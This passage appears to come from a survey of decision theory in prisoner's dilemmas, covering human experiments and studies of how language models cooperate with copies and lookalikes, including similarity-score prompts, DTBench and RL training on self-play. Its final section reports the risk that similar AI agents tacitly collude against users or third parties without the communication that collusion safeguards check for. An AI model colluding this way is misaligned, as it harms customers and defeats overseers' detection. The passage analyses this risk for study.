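Misunderstanding is common in these games. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots that cooperated until the player defected and then always defected. After defecting, a player could gain nothing by cooperating again in that game, yet 52% of participants in the laboratory and 54% of those online did so at least once. They did this less often as they gained experience.

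Confusion about the payoffs is a poor explanation for Shafir and Tversky's results, since confused players should also have made mistakes when they knew the other player's move, yet only 3% cooperated with a known defector. Players may instead understand every payoff but not realize that defecting is always better until someone tells them the other player's move. This subtler misunderstanding is harder to rule out.

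### Models of players who expect a match

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami model projection with a function that gives what a player expects the other to do for each choice she might make. She is reasoning causally if her forecast is the same for every choice, and she should cooperate if she expects an exact match. In an *evidential equilibrium*, each player makes the best choice according to her own function. Her expectations can be wrong, unlike in Spohn's dependency equilibrium. For example, Rose may give her cap because she expects Bill to match her, while Bill reasons causally and keeps his.

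Al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that the population is a mixture of evidential and causal reasoners. This fits the evidence, but partly because the model is so flexible. A suitable mixture could produce any rate of cooperation, and they don't estimate the proportions. The functions that link a player's own choice to what they expect others to choose can also take almost any form. Suppose two players each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that for every division in which both get something, there is a pair of functions that supports it.

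Daley and Sadowski (2017) model players who act as if others may match their choices. The model yields a testable prediction that groups who cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma will also be better at reaching the outcome that is best for everyone in coordination games. In a supplement (2016), they show that the model is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity.

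### Why the experiments don't settle how one ought to choose

Experiments can show what people expect and which information changes their choices. But even if many people reason evidentially, the experiments don't show whether they are right to.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami call it a heuristic, not a valid form of inference. They argue that, as a matter of logic, an option must be better overall if it is better both when an event has happened and when it hasn't. But Ahmed's example of the student showed that this fails when the choice makes a difference to the event. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what counts as making a difference, and they can't settle that by logic alone.

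Evidential decision theory recommends the pattern that Shafir and Tversky found to a player who thinks the other is likely enough to match her choice. Her choice is evidence about his move only while she doesn't know it, so she cooperates until she learns his move and then defects. A causal decision theorist can describe the cooperation as a common error that disappears when people learn the other player's move.

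Data on how people choose can also change what evidential decision theory recommends, because a player who already knows how often people like her partner cooperate learns little more about his choice from her own.

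## How do AI models choose against copies and lookalikes?

Recent language models nearly always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma if the prompt gives no information about the other player. Many cooperate if the prompt describes the other player as reasoning much as they do. These models can face a real twin prisoner's dilemma, because two instances of a model can share weights and read the same prompt. A company can run thousands of instances at once.

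Two agents built on the same model may not be perfect twins, because their instructions or surrounding software may differ. Even identical instances may respond differently, since models' outputs are usually partly random. Weaker similarity is common, because many users pick one of the few most capable models and developers train different models on overlapping text.

### Telling a model how similar the other player is

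Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single games of this kind, whether or not they reason before answering. Other recent studies had found that models with stronger reasoning are less cooperative.

Kundu and colleagues then added a similarity score to the game. They gave nine models the standard payoffs, told them to get as many points as they could, and said that the other player's decision-making was "X% similar" to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They explained that the score described how similarly the two players reason when they face the same strategic problem, and that the other player saw the same score. They also said that each player was independently trying to maximize its own points, so that the models would not read the score as an instruction to cooperate. Each model replied with a probability for each move,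 and the researchers collected ten replies at every score.

| | Similarity not mentioned | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Defect | Defect at 0%, and cooperate fully from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to zero |
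| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Defects | Defects at every score |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes the two moves | Still mixes them, cooperating slightly more |

Claude Haiku's 70% is a rough figure because there were only ten replies at each score. But the first six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating, a change too large and consistent to be chance.

The researchers had another model check the models' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. The player's own payoff was an important consideration at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of replies. Hardly any replies gave the players' combined payoff as a reason, so the models don't seem to cooperate out of concern for the other player, a motive that is hard to rule out in people. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always show what produced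 the answer.

### What a score of 60% could mean

The models did not all interpret the score the same way. In one reply, Claude Haiku treated a score of 80% as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. It calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, the values Jeffrey's formula gives. On this reading, a model should cooperate when the score is above 75%.

More often, the models treated the score as the chance that the other player would follow their reasoning, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Given a score of 40%, Qwen calculated that cooperating was worth 0.8 and defecting was worth 1. On this reading, the score equals the dependence gap, and a model should cooperate when the score is above 50%.

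The six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, which fits either reading. In a second experiment that helps to distinguish the two, Kundu and colleagues raised the value of the other player's cooperation from 2 to 5, and then to 10, while cooperating still lowered a player's own payoff by 1. If the score is the chance of a match, a model should cooperate above 60% when the value is 5 and above 55% when it is 10. If the score is the gap, the thresholds are 20% and 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%, so they must have been using something like the gap. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 should not affect either calculation, and it did not change the models' choices.

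At the highest of four reasoning settings, Gemini switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating, as a player who maximizes expected points should. With less reasoning, it switched more gradually.

The models did worse with three players. Each player could contribute one point to a common pool. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally, so every point contributed returned half a point to each player. Suppose a player contributes, and each of the others follows with probability *b*. She gets back half a point from her own contribution and expects another *b* points from the other two, so she gains if *b* is above 1/2, the same threshold as before. Yet only Gemini contributed often once the score reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed at all. If the models were reliably doing the evidential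 calculation, the third player should not have made so much difference.

GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the score was 100%. In a typical reply, it checked that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and concluded that both players would see this and defect. Claude Haiku sometimes argued the same way at 80% and 100%. These replies illustrate Binmore's point that two players who reason alike may share a reason for defecting. This may also explain why Claude Haiku cooperated less at the highest scores. The more alike the players are, the more certain it is that the other will also notice that defecting dominates. A reply that starts from dominance never compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

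### Scores with nothing behind them

A similarity score is useful only if it is evidence of how the other player will choose, but several models responded to scores that gave no such evidence. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was currently unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues also told the models where the score came from. Some prompts attributed it to a test of moral judgment, personality or expert knowledge, and others to a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Control prompts attributed it to sequences of die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process had generated and assigned to each model, so even a perfect match between two models would not indicate how either would play.

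The source of the similarity score made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant it was. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the score was based on matching coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized that such a score was noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

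The models' choices also depended on whether the prompt described how similar the players were or how different, as in "80% similar" and "20% different". When the prompt described difference, Gemini's choices hardly changed, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the other player was 0% different, and Claude Haiku always defected. The two descriptions contain the same information, so a model that was only calculating expected payoffs would have made the same choices with both.

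The researchers then measured the models' actual similarity, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. Five models' answers agreed often on moral dilemmas, personality questions and Newcomb-like problems, but much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. When the researchers told the models their similarity scores and had them play each other, the models averaged 1.73 points with scores from the moral dilemmas and 1.71 with scores from the personality questions. With scores from the exam, they nearly always defected and averaged 1.02.

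In a further test, each model judged its similarity to another by reading the other's answers and explanations, without seeing its own. The researchers didn't tell it that they would use its judgment in a game. The models judged themselves highly similar even on the exam where they often disagreed. When the game used these judgments, the average payoff in the exam condition rose to 1.62.

The higher average doesn't show that the judgments were accurate. GPT-5.4 mini also received high similarity scores, but it had defected at every score in the first experiment. A model that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of such a score will get nothing. Two models can agree about moral dilemmas and explain themselves similarly but make opposite choices in a prisoner's dilemma, so a score based on their moral judgments and explanations can be a poor guide to whether they will choose alike in the game.

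### Copies, strangers and partners with a record

Models could also cooperate with similar players because they favor their own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* by separating the other player's identity from whether its choice was correlated with the model's own. They analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other player's choices were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

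Telling a model that it is playing against itself may therefore affect its choice only because the model infers that the two will decide alike. In a 2025 experiment, Long and Teplica found that models changed their contributions in a repeated public goods game when told that the other player was the same model, identified by name. That result alone could reflect favoritism. A stranger whose choices are correlated with the model's provides a better test, because a model that favored its own kind would have no reason to treat a stranger as well as a copy.

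In both of these experiments, the prompt stated how the players were related. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to infer the relationship. Some saw a complete record of their past games with each other. Others had played separately against the same computer-controlled characters and could compare how each model had behaved. The models that planned ahead settled consistently into stable cooperation, whereas standard game theory predicts mutual defection.

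Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their theory of embedded agents, in which a model that finds its partner similar can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too. But when the model sees a record of past games with the same partner, it could also be cooperating to reciprocate earlier cooperation. Records of games against other characters largely rule out this explanation, because the two models have no earlier cooperation to reciprocate, but they can still show that a partner is generous as well as similar. A stricter test would compare partners with equally cooperative records who differ in how closely they resemble the model.

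### Which decision theory the models favor

Researchers can also ask models about such problems directly. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published a set of questions, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, now called DTBench. Some questions have correct answers and test whether a model can work out what each decision theory recommends. Others ask what the model itself would choose or which theory it agrees with.

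More capable models tend to favor evidential over causal decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues first found this pattern, and Kundu and colleagues quote a similar finding from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's 2026 report on its tests of that model. The correlation between answering the factual questions well and rejecting causal decision theory is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

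Nobody has established why more capable models lean more toward the evidential answer. The reason can't only be that they are more able to work out what that answer is. Oesterheld and colleagues compared questions about the same scenario and found that a model's general ability still predicted its preference after they accounted for how well it understood the scenario. More capable models may find the evidential arguments more convincing. They may also have trained on more text from sites such as LessWrong, where those arguments are popular.

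The benchmark does not generally distinguish evidential from functional decision theory, because the two agree on most of its questions. When asked openly which theory is correct, models often name functional decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it in 100 replies out of 100. A model may not act on the theory it endorses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's answers are a reason not to assume that every OpenAI model would defect against its copy as GPT-5.4 mini does.

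### Training a model on games against itself

The same research note describes an experiment that pushed a model toward causal decision theory. The experimenters thought developers might increasingly train models by having them interact with other agents, including copies of themselves, and wanted to know whether this could change a model's views as well as its moves.

Kimi K2.6 was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score well. The payoffs were the standard ones with 1 subtracted from each, and cooperating lowered the player's payoff by 1 and raised its copy's by 2. The 32 prompts put the game in various settings. In one, two instances of the same model run market stalls, and each decides whether to keep the standard price or cut it.

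At each training step, the model gave 16 answers to a prompt. The experimenters graded each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15. Training made answers graded above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate:

1. A cooperating answer faces 11 cooperators among the other 15. It pays 1 and receives 2 × 11/15 on average, so its grade is about 0.47.
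2. A defecting answer faces 12 cooperators. It pays nothing and receives 2 × 12/15, so its grade is 1.6.
3. The average for the group is 0.75. The cooperating answers are about 0.28 below it, and the defecting answers are 0.85 above it.

Training therefore makes cooperation less likely. The same happens with any other mix of cooperating and defecting answers, because defecting always gets a higher grade than cooperating in the same group. If all 16 answers make the same choice, each one's grade equals the average, and training has no effect.

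Each answer earns 1 if the whole group cooperates and nothing if the whole group defects. But the method scores each answer only on its own result against the other 15, taking their choices as given, so it never compares one group with another. A causal decision theorist compares her options in the same way, which leaves out the advantage of the whole group cooperating, a superrational player's reason to cooperate.

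After 70 steps, the training had converged. The effects went beyond the game itself:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 20 replies | 18 of 20 |
| Favors causal decision theory after reading that most LessWrong users take one box | 11.8% | 25.4% |

When asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose causal decision theory. On the 130 benchmark questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, while two moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with evidential decision theory.

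The effect of training depended on how the experimenters asked the question. The trained model never agreed, in 20 replies, that LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the twin prisoner's dilemma, even though it usually called the same behavior irrational when the question didn't mention the site. It reasoned its way to agreeing with most LessWrong users that cooperation is rational. Training had changed the model's default answer, but the model could still reconstruct the argument for cooperation.

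The experimenters stress that they designed the setup to produce the effect as easily as possible. Developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that copy the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general training with other agents could have a similar effect, and there might be far more of it, but the effect could also be much weaker and noisier. Developers might be able to reverse it easily with other training. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice. The experimenters propose that one team try to produce it under more realistic conditions while another tries to prevent it.

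Among released models, the more capable ones tend to favor causal decision theory less. If their training does push them toward that theory, other influences have so far outweighed it.

### Why do the models cooperate?

A model that cooperates with a lookalike might be treating its own choice as evidence of what the lookalike will do, repeating an argument from the literature, or reacting to suggestive words in the prompt. Kundu and colleagues' experiments can partly separate these explanations. A model that reasons evidentially should ignore random scores and should cooperate at lower scores when cooperation is worth more, whether the prompt mentions similarities or differences.

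| | Cooperates at lower scores when cooperation is worth more | Still cooperates when the prompt gives differences | Mostly ignores random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | Yes | Yes, slightly less | Yes |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | Yes | Only at 0% different | Yes |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Yes, except at very high scores | No | No |

DeepSeek comes closest to what evidential reasoning predicts, though it did poorly in the three-player game. Gemini does the right calculation but doesn't check whether the number it puts in is meaningful. Claude Haiku's choices depend so much on the wording that they are weak evidence of a consistent decision method.

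Models are familiar with the literature. In a reply from the start of its training, Kimi first argued that cutting the price was the dominant strategy, then recalled Hofstadter's superrationality and decided to keep the standard price. It also guessed the prompt's purpose: "Many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation". A model that notices this may cooperate because cooperation looks like the expected answer.

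Memory alone doesn't explain the results, because a model that had only learned to cooperate with its copies would not start cooperating at a score of 20% in one game and 50% in another. But a model can learn an argument from its training data and apply it correctly. Familiarity with the arguments is a bigger problem for treating the models' opinions as support for the evidential side. Models trained on the same essays are not independent judges, so their agreement adds little support beyond the essays' own arguments.

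Other experiments also show that wording can matter a lot. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families of models. *More at Stake* (2026) had five models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas as either a selfish or a cooperative character. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more as the selfish character. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more as the cooperative character, even though multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change the game. Kundu and colleagues found no such effect when they multiplied the payoffs in their experiment, but they started with payoffs of up to 3 and only increased them.

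These differences make it risky to generalize from one model or prompt to another. *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, an online post, argues that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It recommends studying how particular properties of agents affect the outcome. Individual models are at least somewhat predictable. After observing a model in five to ten scenarios, Za and colleagues could account for about half of the variation in its behavior in new ones, and for 70% in the best case.

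### Cooperation at other people's expense

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is good for everyone in the game, but it can harm people outside it. For example, if the two market stalls in Kimi's training both keep the standard price, both vendors do well but their customers pay more. A model that cuts its price defects against its copy but helps the customers.

Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties. Ordinary safeguards against collusion check for communication or agreements, but agents that cooperate because they expect to think alike need neither. Training that favors defection would make such collusion less likely, but would also make models worse at the kinds of cooperation people want from them.

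Widespread similarity among agents is also risky even when they aren't trying to collude. If many of them respond to events in the same way, they can all make the same mistake at once, which could be especially damaging in financial markets. And since some models cooperate because of a meaningless similarity score, someone could give an agent a false score and then defect against it. Kundu and colleagues therefore advise against using similarity scores that nobody can verify.
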